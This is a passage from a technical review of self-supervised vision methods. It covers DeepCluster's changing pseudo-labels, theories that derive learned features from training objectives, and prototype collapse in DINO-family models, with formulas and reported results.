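The opening step leaves out the random crops, which favor features that change little when an image is cropped or mirrored. A person can state this requirement without knowing the clusters. The convolutional architecture also shapes what the network learns, whatever the labels are.

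The second step describes the computation almost correctly, since k-means receives only features. But the features depend on the images as well as the weights, and the Flickr experiment shows how much the choice of images can matter. The labels also depend on $k$, and people choose both the images and $k$ before training begins.

The third step omits the possibility of studying clusters without knowing how the network represents their contents. A person can see that a cluster consists of drawings, and researchers can compare clusters with human labels. These observations give some information about what the task requires, but they don't show which features caused the drawings to be grouped together.

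The circle also disappears once the epochs are written out in order. Let $\theta_t$ be the network's weights after epoch $t$, and let $y_t$ be the labels used in that epoch. Then training proceeds as

$$\theta_0 \rightarrow y_1 \rightarrow \theta_1 \rightarrow y_2 \rightarrow \theta_2 \rightarrow \cdots \rightarrow y_{500} \rightarrow \theta_{500}.$$

The labels for each epoch depend on the features from the previous epoch, so the dependence is not circular. Training starts with random weights, which contain no learned features to explain. Mustapha and colleagues studied this starting point directly by comparing the first clusters with human labels.

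A person could follow all of the roughly 2.5 million weight updates in the chain and still not understand why some filters respond to blur. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, describe this problem for networks in general. A programmer can define an image classifier and its training in under 100 lines of code and then inspect every weight, yet nobody can say how the trained network tells a cat from a dog.

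Lillicrap and Kording argue that meaningful understanding requires a compact description, and that one may not exist for a network that has learned much about a complicated world. For example, a player can avoid ever losing at tic-tac-toe by following three rules, but nobody knows a short set of rules for playing Go well. They conclude that, for now, we understand networks best through their architecture, loss and learning rule.

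On this view, DeepCluster is already fairly well understood, because its procedure is short and the loop is part of it. This is a reasonable answer to the charge of circularity. But Lillicrap and Kording value such procedures partly because they allow useful predictions, and here the procedure was not enough to predict even the best number of clusters. It also specifies how to compute the labels, but nobody can list the correct ones for epoch 100 without running the first 99 epochs, whereas a person can list those for rotation prediction in advance. This makes the features harder to explain, but it does not make the explanation circular.

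### What a nameable label leaves unexplained

Hand-designed tasks have labels that people can name, but they still leave room for shortcuts, as the jigsaw task showed. Doersch, Gupta and Efros (2015), in *Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction*, cut pairs of neighbouring patches from photographs and trained a network to predict which of eight positions, such as "bottom right", the second patch occupied relative to the first. They hoped this would require the network to recognise objects and their parts. To prevent it from matching lines across the border instead, they left a gap of about half a patch's width between the patches and shifted each patch by up to seven pixels.

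When Doersch, Gupta and Efros searched for patches with similar features, some matches came from the same place in their photographs, whatever the patches showed. The cause was chromatic aberration, a lens effect that Noroozi and Favaro later guarded against in the jigsaw task. Some cameras shrink the green part of the picture towards the centre relative to the red and blue parts, so the separation between green and magenta reveals where on the lens a patch lay. If the network can locate both patches this way, it can work out their relative position without recognising anything.

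Doersch and colleagues tested this by training another network to predict a patch's absolute position in the photograph. On the 10% of photographs where it did best, the average error was 0.255, compared with 0.371 for always guessing the centre. They then removed the green-magenta component from every pixel by multiplying its colour values by

$$B = I - \frac{a^\top a}{a a^\top}, \qquad a = [-1, 2, -1],$$

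where $I$ is the matrix that leaves colours unchanged. A greenish pixel with red, green and blue values of (0.2, 0.6, 0.2), for instance, becomes the neutral grey (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). The change is barely visible in their example photograph, but the error rose to 0.321. The comparison with guessing flatters the network, because it covers only the photographs where the network did best. The rise in error after the correction is better evidence that the network was using the colour fringes.

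*Improvements to context based self-supervised learning* (2017) notes that aberration is a usable but unreliable clue, because it varies between lenses. A network could rely on it in some photographs and on objects in others, and answer "bottom right" both times. To find out which clue it used, researchers have to inspect the features and change the input, as they do with DeepCluster.

The named label did help Doersch and colleagues recognise colour fringes as a shortcut, because they knew that the network was supposed to work out position from objects and their parts. A cluster number provides no such standard for judging what the network detects. If k-means has grouped photographs with blurred backgrounds, detecting blur is a correct way to predict that cluster, even if it does little to help with recognising objects. Even the decision to remove colour from DeepCluster's input depended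 on a judgement about the downstream task.

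## Deriving what is learned from the training objective

Caron and colleagues had to look at DeepCluster's filters before they knew to remove colour from the input, because they could not have learned this from its formulas. A theory that derived the features from the training objective would predict which information a network keeps, which could spare researchers some of this trial and error. Several recent theories do this for objectives that stay fixed during training. None of them covers DeepCluster as it stands, because DeepCluster gets new labels every epoch.

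### The information that two views share

*Which Tasks Survive Self-Supervised Learning?* (Luthra, Bryant et al., 2026) studies networks that learn to give similar features to two random views of an image, such as two crops with altered colours. Two views of a face may share the smile, the hair and the background. The paper's theory predicts which of these a classifier can still identify from the features after training.

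Its main tool is the two-view operator. Take any rule $f$ that gives each view a number, such as its brightness. The operator $T$ replaces the number for a view $x$ with the average number that the rule gives to a second view of the same image:

$$(Tf)(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X^{(2)}) \mid X^{(1)} = x\big].$$

If the numbers barely change, the rule measures something stable across views. If they shrink towards the overall average, cropping or recolouring destroys what the rule measures. For some rules, called modes, the operator only multiplies every number by a constant $\lambda_j$, so $T\psi_j = \lambda_j \psi_j$. This constant lies between 0 and 1 and is larger for more stable modes.

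Suppose that faces differ only in whether they smile and whether their hair is dark, and that the two properties are independent and evenly split. Every view keeps the smile, so the smile has a stability of 1. Recolouring flips the hair colour with probability 0.3. If we score hair colour as +1 or −1, its average value in a view is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 times its value in the original. Each view is recoloured independently, so the stability of hair colour is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16.

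Luthra and colleagues then consider a network $F$ with $r$ features that solves

$$\max_F \; \mathbb{E}\big[\langle F(X^{(1)}), F(X^{(2)})\rangle\big] \quad \text{such that} \quad \mathbb{E}[F(X)] = 0, \;\; \mathbb{E}[F(X)F(X)^\top] = I_r.$$

The first part rewards agreement between views. The conditions require every feature to have mean zero and variance one, and to be uncorrelated with the others. DeepCluster applies this whitening before k-means, but here it is part of the training objective. Luthra and colleagues prove that the best network keeps exactly the $r$ most stable modes, up to a rotation, as long as the last mode kept is strictly more stable than the next. In the example, a network with one feature keeps the smile but not the hair colour.

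To apply this to a particular task, they take a yes-or-no label $Y$, scored as +1 or −1, with both answers equally common. The best guess from a single view is $\eta(x) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X = x]$, which is near 1 or −1 when the view settles the answer and near 0 when it reveals nothing. Captured posterior energy, $B$, measures how much of this best guess a weighted sum of the features can reproduce. For the best network it is

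$$B = \sum_{j=1}^{r} \beta_j^2, \qquad \beta_j = \mathbb{E}[\eta(X)\,\psi_j(X)],$$

where $\beta_j$ is the overlap between the best guess and mode $j$. With one feature, $B$ is 1 for the smile and 0 for hair colour. Even a network that kept every mode would only reach 0.16 for hair colour, because the recoloured views are themselves unreliable.

### What captured energy implies

$B$ also determines how well the features separate the two answers. Draw a line through the average features of each class, add up the variances of the two classes along that line, and divide by the squared distance between the averages. For whitened features, this directional variance equals

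$$\tilde V = \frac{1-B}{2B}.$$

Whitening fixes the total variance along the line at 1. With $B = 0.8$, the gap between the class averages accounts for 0.8 of that variance, which leaves an average of 0.2 within each class. The resulting value is 0.2/1.6 = 0.125.

Luthra and colleagues use $B$ to limit the error of a simple classifier that assigns an image to the class with the nearer average. If $m$ labelled examples per class are available for estimating the averages, the expected error is at most

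$$1 - B + \frac{r-B}{m} + \frac{1-B}{1-B+2mB}.$$

With 10 features, $B = 0.8$ and 200 examples per class, the three terms are 0.2, 0.046 and 0.0006, so the error is at most about 0.25. With 20 examples per class, the second term grows to 0.46 and the limit to about 0.67, which is useless for a two-way choice because random guessing is wrong only half the time. The limit is below 0.5 with 32 or more examples per class.

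The formula gives a conservative upper bound on the error because it has to hold however the features are distributed. In this example, the bound never falls below 20%, even with unlimited labels. If the values along the line followed a bell curve with the same spread in both classes, the error with unlimited labels would be only about 2%.

K-means clusters may not match the label even when $B$ is high. In the example, the difference between the classes makes up 0.8 of a total variance of 10, or 8%. K-means reduces the squared distances summed over all ten directions, so it may well divide the images along directions other than the one that separates the classes. A linear probe could then predict the label easily even though no cluster corresponds to it.

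### Tests on faces and simple shapes

Luthra and colleagues trained two networks on CelebA, about 200,000 face photographs each labeled with 40 yes-or-no attributes, and also tested three networks already trained on ImageNet. For the easiest attributes, $B$ came close to 1 with a moderate number of features, but the average over all 40 was lower. Trained networks generally captured more than networks with random weights.

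They estimated $B$ on one half of the training photographs and used it to predict the directional variance on the other half. The predictions agreed with the measurements over more than two orders of magnitude. The formula is an algebraic identity for any whitened features, including those of an untrained network, so the agreement mainly shows that estimates of $B$ carry over to new photographs.

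The upper bound on the error was above the measured error in every test. When one of the networks was used to tell men from women, the bound fell from 0.49 with one example per class to 0.16 with 500, whereas the best earlier bound was still above 2 with 500. But computing the new bound requires $B$, which researchers have to estimate from labelled images.

In a more relevant test, Luthra and colleagues calculated $B$ from all of a network's features and again from its most stable modes alone. For the ImageNet networks, the median difference was below 0.05. In one of these networks, which has 2,048 features, they kept only 763 directions. The stable part of the features thus holds most of the information about the attributes. However, they found the modes in the features of trained networks, so the test does not show that anyone could have predicted those features before training.

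The same relationships appeared on dSprites and 3DShapes, which contain computer-generated shapes of known size and position. Estimating the modes involved no random alterations, so both views of an image were identical. These results therefore support the geometry but do not test stability across views.

The proofs assume unlimited data, exact whitening, and a network that has reached the best possible solution. They also assume balanced yes-or-no tasks and views drawn independently from the same image. DeepCluster violates the most basic assumption, that the rule for pairing views never changes. It trains the network to give images the same label if k-means put them in the same cluster, and k-means may group them differently in the next epoch.

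### How classes emerge during training

The theory of Luthra and colleagues describes only the end of training. Ben-Shaul and colleagues found that grouping by class improved throughout training. They worked mainly with VICReg, which regularises training with penalties that keep the features varied and uncorrelated. They trained on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs whose 100 classes also form 20 broader groups, such as fish.

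During VICReg training, the part of the loss that rewards agreement between views improved little, while the penalties fell and linear probe accuracy rose on both the 100 classes and the 20 groups. To check whether the features were simply becoming better at separating any labels, the researchers trained a second network on the real classes and saved its predictions at different stages, from arbitrary early ones to late ones close to the true classes. As VICReg training went on, probes on its features got better at matching the second network's later predictions but hardly improved on the nearly random ones.

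Ben-Shaul and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how penalties that never refer to classes produce this grouping, but the two-view operator suggests an answer. Luthra and colleagues also analyse an objective with a penalty of this kind and prove that its best solution keeps the same stable modes but stretches them by different amounts. The penalty stops the network from repeating its most stable feature, so it has to find others. If cropping and recolouring rarely change an object's class, some of these features should carry information about class. This explanation fits the observations but does not predict when each mode should appear during training.

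DeepCluster has no such penalty. It relies on repairing empty clusters, which affects the labels, and on balanced sampling, which affects the choice of training images, to keep images apart. Researchers would have to repeat the measurements on DeepCluster to find out whether its features come to match classes in the same way.

### Training on labels with cross-entropy

Other theories start from cross-entropy, the loss that DeepCluster does use. In an extreme case, every image is its own class. *Unsupervised Learning on a DIET* (2023) presents DIET, a simplified version of this older idea in which the network learns to predict an image's position in the dataset. It seems surprising that such labels could teach a network anything general.

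Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process*, prove that they can under certain conditions. This is an identifiability result, meaning a proof that training recovers the hidden quantities that produced the data. They assume that every image comes from a list of hidden factors $z$, such as size and position, and that two different lists never produce the same image. The factors lie on a sphere, where each class forms a round cloud around a centre $v_c$:

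$$p(z \mid c) \propto e^{\kappa \langle v_c, z\rangle}.$$

A larger $\kappa$ makes the clouds tighter. If all classes are equally common, the probability that an image with factors $z$ belongs to class $c$ is also proportional to $e^{\kappa \langle v_c, z\rangle}$. A classifier with a softmax layer gives a probability proportional to $e^{\beta \langle w_c, f(x)\rangle}$, where $w_c$ holds its weights for the class and $\beta$ is a scale. Cross-entropy is lowest when the two probabilities match. Dividing the probability of class $c$ by that of another class $a$ and taking logarithms gives

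$$\beta \langle w_c - w_a, f(x) \rangle = \kappa \langle v_c - v_a, z \rangle.$$

Each pair of classes gives one such equation. If the centres are spread out in enough directions, the equations together imply that the features $f(x)$ are a linear function of the hidden factors. A linear probe can then recover every factor, including those that vary within a class.

The proof for DIET's labels is similar. It also shows that the classifier ends up with the same weights for all images of one class, although it never receives the classes. This depends on the strong assumption that the altered versions of one photograph vary as much as all photographs of its class. Crops of one beagle do not show the whole range of beagles, and Reizinger and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption may be unrealistic.

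In simulations with class labels, a linear map from the features explained 99.8% of the variation in five hidden factors, but only 82.1% with 20 factors and 65.5% when the clouds were very tight. Another test checked whether other properties could be read from the features of networks trained to classify simple objects. In 3DShapes, the correlation between predicted and true object size was 0.21 using raw pixels and 0.99 using a convnet's features. For networks trained on ImageNet labels, probes predicted most human-annotated properties, such as texture or shape, better than chance. These annotations are only a proxy for the hidden factors, which are unknown for real photographs.

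Reizinger and colleagues write that an "(almost) arbitrary classification task" is enough, but the labels still have to fit the round clouds, and k-means labels may not. K-means divides the feature space along straight borders, which can run through the middle of a cloud. With 10,000 clusters for the 1,000 ImageNet classes, this probably happens often. One epoch of training also leaves the loss well above its minimum. Even where the theorem holds, the features can be any invertible linear mixture of the factors, so it does not determine what an individual feature responds to.

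*A Probabilistic Model behind Self-Supervised Learning* (Bizeul, Schölkopf and Allen, 2024) discusses DeepCluster directly and reaches a different conclusion. In its model, a label determines the content of an image, such as the object, and a second variable adds style, such as colour or orientation. The paper shows that cross-entropy training pulls the features of images with the same label towards a single point and spreads different labels apart. The same applies to DeepCluster, except that the labels depend on which images the network tends to place together. The features should therefore lose whatever distinguishes the images within a cluster.

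The evidence supports this prediction for contrastive methods and VICReg. When Bizeul and colleagues trained networks to reconstruct images from these methods' features, the reconstructions often had the wrong colours or orientation. Features from their own method, which also learns to reconstruct its input, were better for predicting hair colour in CelebA. They did not run these tests on DeepCluster.

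The two results conflict because they rest on different assumptions about how certain the label is. In the model of Reizinger and colleagues, the classes overlap, so the network has to estimate how likely each class is, which requires the exact factors. If the image determines the label, the training objective doesn't require the network to preserve differences within a class. DeepCluster probably lies in between. K-means assigns each photograph to one cluster, but a random crop may not show enough to identify which. The labels also change every epoch, so the features of any one cluster have little time to shrink to a point.

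### Tracing features to training examples

Zarvandi, Timothy and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Self-Supervised Learning via Representer Landmarks and Nyström Approximation*, explain features by pointing to influential training examples. Their framework, KREPES, first approximates a trained network with a simpler model based on a similarity score $k$. Two inputs are similar if small changes to the network's weights affect its outputs for both in similar ways. The features of a new input $x$ then become a weighted sum,

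$$f(x) = \sum_{l} k(x_l, x)\, A_l + \gamma,$$

where the $x_l$ are selected training examples called landmarks, $A_l$ is a list of weights for each landmark, and $\gamma$ is a constant shift. KREPES starts with weights that reflect only the similarities among the landmarks. It then calculates one step that reduces the self-supervised loss. A landmark's influence on $x$ is its similarity to $x$ multiplied by the size of the change in its weights.

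The approximation seems reasonably close. Its downstream accuracy was within about one percentage point of the original network's on all five datasets tested. On ImageNet, the three most influential landmarks belonged to the same class as the test image in each example shown.

Zarvandi and colleagues studied Adult, a table of census records that researchers use to predict income. They measured how much more closely a person's influential landmarks matched that person on each property than random records did. The difference was far larger for gender and family relationship than for education and occupation. They conclude that the network relies on demographic proxies for income, even though it never received income labels.

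The ranking may partly reflect how matches are measured. Two random people agree on a two-valued property about half the time, so choosing good landmarks can raise the score from 0.5 to 1. On a property with many levels, random pairs can already score 0.8 because near misses count as partial matches, leaving less room for improvement. The features may still group people by gender, but comparing each property's score with the highest score possible for that property would be a fairer test. Testing the claim about income would also require removing gender from the records and measuring how much worse income prediction becomes.

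KREPES requires a loss that changes smoothly with the weights, and Zarvandi and colleagues applied it to methods such as VICReg. They use a k-means starting procedure only to choose landmarks. Applied to the last epoch of DeepCluster, with the labels held fixed, KREPES could show which images influenced the features through the classifier. But a training image also influences where the centroids lie, and so which labels other images receive. A method that relies on a smooth loss cannot capture this effect, because the labels change in jumps. Researchers could instead remove some images, repeat the whole training and compare the features, but this would take far more computation.

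### Judging the assumption behind a task

In *Quantitative Estimation of Target Task Performance from Unsupervised Pretext Task*, Jia, Han and colleagues (2025) ask how useful a pretext task will be. They treat each task as an assumption about the data, such as "rotating a picture does not change its label". The assumption is learnable if the model can satisfy it, reliable if the true labels satisfy it, and complete if satisfying it is enough to get the downstream answer right. The rotation assumption is unreliable for handwritten digits, since a 6 turned upside down becomes a 9.

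If $R_1$, $R_2$ and $R_3$ are the rates of failure in learnability, reliability and completeness, each counted only among the cases that passed the earlier tests, then

$$\text{downstream error} \le 1 - (1-R_1)(1-R_2)(1-R_3).$$

For example, if the failure rates are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the downstream error is at most 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 0.5. The formula is little more than the multiplication rule for probabilities, so its usefulness depends on whether researchers can easily estimate the three rates.

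Jia and colleagues estimated these properties from five labelled and 50 unlabelled images per class, by training one small-scale model on the pretext task and another on the labels. They compared 115 tasks, made from eleven kinds of alteration at different strengths. Every task required the model to give the same output for two altered versions of an image, so tasks using rotation required it to ignore the angle rather than predict it. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between estimated and actual performance after full self-supervised training was 0.82. It fell to 0.22 when the estimate used learnability alone, but only to 0.81 when learnability was left out. How well a model could do its pretext task was therefore a poor guide to the task's value.

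None of the 115 tasks involved clustering. For DeepCluster, the corresponding assumption would be that images in the same cluster share a label, and its reliability can change each time k-means runs. Researchers could use an untrained network to estimate the three rates for the first clustering. To forecast the final result, they would also need to predict how training changes the rates, because the later clusters do not exist yet.

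### What a theory of alternating k-means would need

Within a single epoch, DeepCluster's labels are fixed, and the two-view operator could be adapted to them. Suppose that $X^{(1)}$ and $X^{(2)}$ are random crops of two images drawn independently from the same cluster, with every cluster equally likely. The operator for epoch $t$ would then be

$$(T_t f)(x) = \mathbb{E}_t\big[f(X^{(2)}) \mid X^{(1)} = x\big],$$

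where the subscript means that the pairs come from the clusters of that epoch. The two crops have only their cluster in common, so any property that is equally frequent in every cluster averages out. With 10,000 clusters, at most 9,999 modes can have a stability above zero, apart from the constant one. Researchers could calculate $B$ for a property such as "blurred background" in each epoch and follow whether the labels favour it.

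This would describe what the labels reward, but the theorem about the best network would need a new proof. DeepCluster uses cross-entropy instead of the whitened objective, resets its final layer and trains for only one epoch on each set of labels. A theory would have to predict the features of a partly trained network, and those features still depend on what the network learned in earlier epochs.

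A derivation would also have to predict the next clustering from those features. Knowing that a property is stable is not enough, because the k-means clusters depend on how much of the total variance the property accounts for after PCA and whitening. K-means can also group the same features differently when its random starting points change.

Finally, the theory would have to account for these steps repeating over hundreds of epochs. One approach would be to look for groupings that stay the same when a network is trained on them as labels and its features are clustered again. But putting all images into one cluster also satisfies this condition, and many other groupings may too. The theory would have to predict which of them training reaches from random filters, if it settles on one at all.

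SeLa, the variant by Asano and colleagues that replaces k-means, may be an easier starting point for a theory because both of its steps reduce the same loss. The theory could study one fixed objective, but it would still have to derive the labels and features together.

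## Whether a pseudo-label keeps the same meaning

Describing a cluster in DeepCluster, or developing a theory of the method, requires following the clusters from epoch to epoch, because both a cluster's number and its members can change. Suppose cluster 417 consists of beagles after 100 epochs. After the next clustering, the number 417 may refer to an unrelated group, or the group may have lost some beagles and gained some foxhounds. In later methods with trainable prototypes, dozens of numbers can also refer to the same group.

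### New numbers every epoch

K-means numbers its clusters by the order of its starting points, and Facebook's code chooses new starting points every epoch. A cluster's number would therefore almost certainly change even if every cluster kept the same members.

DeepCluster starts every epoch with a new output layer because the clusters are renumbered. If the program kept the old layer, it might start with one that gave the correct cluster a probability of 90% and spread the other 10% evenly over the remaining 9,999. After renumbering, the correct cluster is usually one of those 9,999, so its probability is about 0.00001 and the loss is about 11.5. A new layer has tiny random weights, so it gives all 10,000 clusters nearly equal probability and starts with a lower loss of about 9.2.

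The layers below keep training while the relearned layer is still close to random. Zhan, Xie and colleagues (2020) argue in *Online Deep Clustering for Unsupervised Representation Learning* that this makes training unstable and can damage the features.

### Images that change cluster

Caron and colleagues measured how much the groups themselves change by calculating the NMI between each clustering and the previous one. NMI ignores how the clusters are numbered, so it would be 1 if only the numbers had changed. It rose during training but levelled off below 0.8. They conclude that a significant fraction of images regularly change cluster, but report that this does not harm training.

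This score is hard to convert into a share of images. It shows that many images move, but not how much of a typical cluster survives. Suppose 1.3 million images form 10,000 clusters of 130 images each. Two unrelated random groupings would then have an NMI of about 0.47, not 0, because such small clusters overlap in patterns that look informative by chance. An NMI of 0.8 would result if about a third of the images left their clusters and scattered individually. It would also result if every cluster broke into six equal pieces that joined pieces of other clusters, so that no new cluster shared more than a sixth of its images with any old one.

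Pseudo-labels can change between epochs because training moves the features, or because k-means often settles on a different grouping when it starts from different points. Running k-means twice on the same features would help to separate these causes. If those two runs also had an NMI of about 0.8, the changes between epochs would be weak evidence of what the network was learning.

Caron and colleagues compared assignments only between neighbouring epochs, so small changes could still add up to a completely different set of assignments after fifty epochs. Facebook's code saves the assignments from every epoch, so anyone who repeats the training could compare distant epochs. The published list covers only the last epoch, and its labels were used in just one of the 500 epochs of training.

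### Keeping the numbers fixed

Zhan and colleagues designed Online Deep Clustering (ODC) to make the labels change gradually. It runs k-means on the whole dataset once, at the start. After that, it stores a feature vector $F_n$ and a label for every image, along with the centroid of every cluster. Whenever a batch of images passes through the network, ODC trains on their stored labels and then blends the new features into the stored ones:

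$$F_n \leftarrow \frac{1}{2}\,\frac{f_\theta(x_n)}{\lVert f_\theta(x_n)\rVert} + \frac{1}{2}\,F_n.$$

The method gives each of these images the number of the nearest centroid, and every ten batches it recalculates the centroids whose membership has changed. A number such as 417 stays attached to one slowly moving centroid, so the network never has to relearn its output layer from scratch.

At the start of training, nearly all the images in a batch changed label. The share then fell to a low level but never reached zero.

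ODC's clusters change gradually except when one shrinks to 20 images or fewer. ODC then moves those images to the nearest larger clusters, splits the largest cluster in two and gives the freed number to one of the halves. Number 417 can therefore switch in a single step from labelling a rare kind of image to labelling half of a common kind. Zhan and colleagues point out that this affects few images, but it would mislead anyone who assumed that a number always keeps the same meaning.

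With a ResNet-50, ODC reached 57.6% on the ImageNet linear probe, compared with 52.2% for the best layer of the ODC paper's own version of DeepCluster. Steadier labels may not account for the whole gain, because ODC also received colour images with randomly altered colours, while DeepCluster received Sobel-filtered ones, and ODC replaced PCA with extra trained layers.

In DeepCluster-v2, Caron and colleagues replaced the output layer with the cluster centroids, so renumbering the clusters no longer harms training. If clusters 417 and 902 swap numbers, their centroids swap places too, and the loss stays the same. This doesn't help a person follow cluster 417, because its number and its members can still change.

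*Stable Cluster Discrimination for Deep Clustering* (2023) instead trains the network on each image's label from the previous epoch. This keeps neighbouring epochs consistent, but the labels lag behind the features. To compensate, the method also uses the network's current prediction for another view of the same image.

### Prototypes that coincide

SwAV and the DINO models learn their prototypes by gradient descent along with the other weights, so a prototype keeps its number throughout training. According to *Self-supervised Pretraining of Visual Features in the Wild* (2021), SwAV takes the dot product of an image's features with every prototype and applies a softmax to the results.

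Govindarajan, Sidén and colleagues (2024), in *On Partial Prototype Collapse in the DINO Family of Self-Supervised Methods*, treat the DINO models as a form of clustering too. Let $y$ be an image's features and $\mu_k$ the prototype of cluster $k$, both scaled to length one. If all clusters are equally common and equally concentrated, the probability that the image belongs to cluster $k$ is

$$P_k(y) = \frac{e^{\kappa \langle \mu_k, y\rangle}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{\kappa \langle \mu_j, y\rangle}},$$

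where a larger $\kappa$ means tighter clusters. This corresponds to round clouds of features on a sphere, like those that Reizinger and colleagues assume in their proof. The network being trained is called the student, and the slowly updated copy whose output it learns to match is the teacher.

To prevent all images from receiving the same features, these methods push each cluster's average probability over all images, $\bar p_k = \mathbb{E}_x[P_k(y(x))]$, towards a chosen value, normally $1/K$. This spreads the images over the $K$ clusters, but it doesn't guarantee that the clusters have different meanings.

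Govindarajan and colleagues found that many prototypes end up pointing in almost the same direction, which they call partial prototype collapse. They sort the prototypes into groups and choose one representative $v$ for each group, such that every prototype $\mu_j$ in the group satisfies

$$1 - \langle v, \mu_j \rangle < 0.025.$$

The left side is the cosine distance, and the threshold corresponds to an angle of 12.84 degrees. Random prototypes would almost never be this close, because in 256 dimensions, a typical size for this space, two random directions are nearly always within about 15 degrees of a right angle. The number of groups is the number of unique prototypes.

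Arteaga and colleagues applied this definition to a wider range of models. CARP resembles DINO but compares images with random subsets of its prototypes. iBOT combines DINO's objective with another, in which the student predicts the clusters of image patches hidden from it. CAPI uses only patch prediction. DINOv2 has separate sets of prototypes, or heads, for whole images and for patches.

| Model | Prototypes at the start | Unique prototypes | Share |
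|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 60,000 | 908 | 1.5% |
| CARP | 65,536 | 7,052 | 10.8% |
| iBOT | 8,192 | 3,057 | 37.3% |
| DINOv2, image-level head | 131,072 | 2,556 | 2.0% |
| DINOv2, patch-level head | 131,072 | 110,201 | 84.1% |
| CAPI | 16,384 | 16,383 | over 99.9% |

Meta had not released DINOv2's prototypes, so the DINOv2 figures come from another team's reproduction and cover 262,144 prototypes in total. The models also differ in architecture and training, so the table does not isolate the effect of any one design choice. Still, DINO's gap is so large that its nominal number of clusters is almost certainly misleading.

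Clusters can also disappear by losing their members. *Self-supervised Reflective Learning through Self-distillation and Online Clustering for Speaker Representation Learning* (2024) describes this in a network that learns to tell voices apart, where clusters with very low prediction confidence shrank and vanished until the number in use stabilized.

### A cheap way to fill every cluster

Govindarajan and colleagues attribute the collapse to the pressure to make all clusters equally common. Suppose there are four prototypes and two natural groups of images, with three-quarters taken outdoors and a quarter indoors. Each prototype should receive an average probability of 1/4. The network could achieve this by learning to distinguish three kinds of outdoor scene, but it is easier to place three prototypes at the same spot among the outdoor images. Each of the three then receives a probability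 of 1/3 from every outdoor image. Averaged over all images, this is 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/4, so the condition is met even though the network has learned only two clusters.

If this is right, larger groups of images should attract more copies of a prototype. Govindarajan and colleagues merged the copies in several DINO and iBOT models and found that prototypes with more copies tended to receive more images. This fits their explanation, although prototypes could also drift towards crowded regions for another reason.

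Varying the initial number of prototypes, $K$, in iBOT from about 2,000 to 10,000 hardly changed the number of unique prototypes or the accuracy, so $K$ did not control how many clusters the network learned in this range.

Changing the target for the averages does not remove the shortcut, because duplicate prototypes can match uneven proportions as well as even ones. iNaturalist 2018 is a collection of photographs of 8,142 species, some far more common than others. On this dataset, a related method with a uniform target kept 3,363 of its 8,142 prototypes unique. A variant whose target allowed for a few common clusters and many rare ones kept 3,005 unique.

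Their remedy is to penalise prototypes for being close together. If $d_k$ is the distance from prototype $k$ to its nearest neighbour, the penalty is

$$L = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log d_k.$$

A prototype at the threshold for a copy is about 0.22 away from its neighbour and contributes 1.5 to the sum. At a distance of 0.01 it contributes 4.6, and the contribution grows without limit as the distance approaches zero. On iNaturalist, adding this penalty to a version of iBOT increased the number of unique prototypes from 1,804 to 7,895 out of 8,192. DINOv2 has a similar penalty that spreads out image features instead of prototypes, and it left the number almost unchanged, at 1,843.

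Having more unique prototypes changed accuracy only slightly. On iNaturalist, linear-probe accuracy rose from 50.1% to 51.1%. With a larger network on ImageNet, it rose from 80.3% to 80.5%, while average accuracy on other datasets fell from 87.3% to 86.6%. Accuracy is therefore a poor way to detect that most of a model's cluster numbers are redundant.

### Fitting the prototypes separately

Arteaga and colleagues attribute prototype collapse to training the prototypes and the feature extractor on the same loss. The prototypes can then reduce the loss by moving together, even if the features do not improve. Once two prototypes coincide, they receive identical updates and cannot separate again. In one comparison, two-thirds of the prototypes had already collapsed after 10 epochs.

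To test this explanation, they stopped the training loss from changing the prototypes. Instead, they fitted the prototypes to the teacher's features with a Gaussian mixture, a model that describes data as a set of overlapping bell-shaped clouds. If $h_i$ is the feature vector of image $i$ and $\gamma_{ik}$ is the share of that image assigned to cloud $k$, then the centre of the cloud is the weighted average

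$$c_k = \frac{\sum_i \gamma_{ik} h_i}{\sum_i \gamma_{ik}}.$$

The program updates running versions of these sums with every batch, then trains the feature extractor with the centres held fixed.

In CARP, the change eliminated the collapse. All the prototypes remained unique, even when Arteaga and colleagues raised the threshold to 0.5, which counted any two prototypes less than 60 degrees apart as copies. With a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, accuracy rose from 67.7% to 69.1% when they classified each image by its nearest neighbours, and stayed at 75.3% with a linear probe. On iNaturalist, accuracy rose from 45.9% to 48.9%.

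The experiment supports their explanation but does not fully isolate it. When one cloud becomes too dominant, the program moves the least-used centre to a new random position and splits the dominant cloud's weight between the two. This step could help keep prototypes apart whatever the training loss. Arteaga and colleagues trained a version without it and found almost the same accuracy, but they do not report its number of unique prototypes. They also prove that two centres with different assignments almost never coincide exactly, though the proof does not rule out centres a few degrees apart, which their definition would count as copies.

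CAPI is harder to interpret. Its teacher takes cluster assignments from a separate clustering module, which Arteaga and colleagues cite as the reason its prototypes stay distinct. However, the teacher's prototypes were unavailable, so they counted an averaged version of the student's prototypes, which are trained jointly with the feature extractor. Joint training evidently need not cause collapse if the student has to predict distinct clusters from another source. The penalty of Govindarajan and colleagues supports a similar conclusion, since it prevents most of the collapse while the prototypes and feature extractor still train jointly.

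The two explanations are compatible. Copies help equalise the clusters, and joint training lets the prototypes move to where copies are useful. But neither explains why DINOv2 kept 84% of its patch-level prototypes and only 2% of its image-level ones.

Fitting DINO's prototypes separately, with all other settings unchanged, reduced its nearest-neighbour accuracy on ImageNet from 68.9% to 27.8%. Arteaga and colleagues recovered most of this loss by adding three changes in turn. A stricter method of spreading images over the clusters raised accuracy to 62.2%, making the teacher's probabilities sharper during training raised it to 67.7%, and cutting the number of prototypes from 65,536 to 2,048 raised it to 68.7%. DINO thus did about as well with 2,048 separately fitted prototypes as with a nominal 65,536, which is less surprising if most of the 65,536 were copies.

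On iNaturalist, separate fitting lowered DINO's accuracy from 45.3% to 36.2%, with settings mostly carried over from ImageNet. Arteaga and colleagues attribute the drop to DINO's sensitivity to very diverse prototypes. But the penalty for close prototypes, which also pushes prototypes apart, raised DINO's accuracy to 49.0% in the same test, so diversity cannot be the whole reason. The results may differ because the two methods move the prototypes differently during training, or because the settings suit one method better.

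### Identifying a cluster to describe

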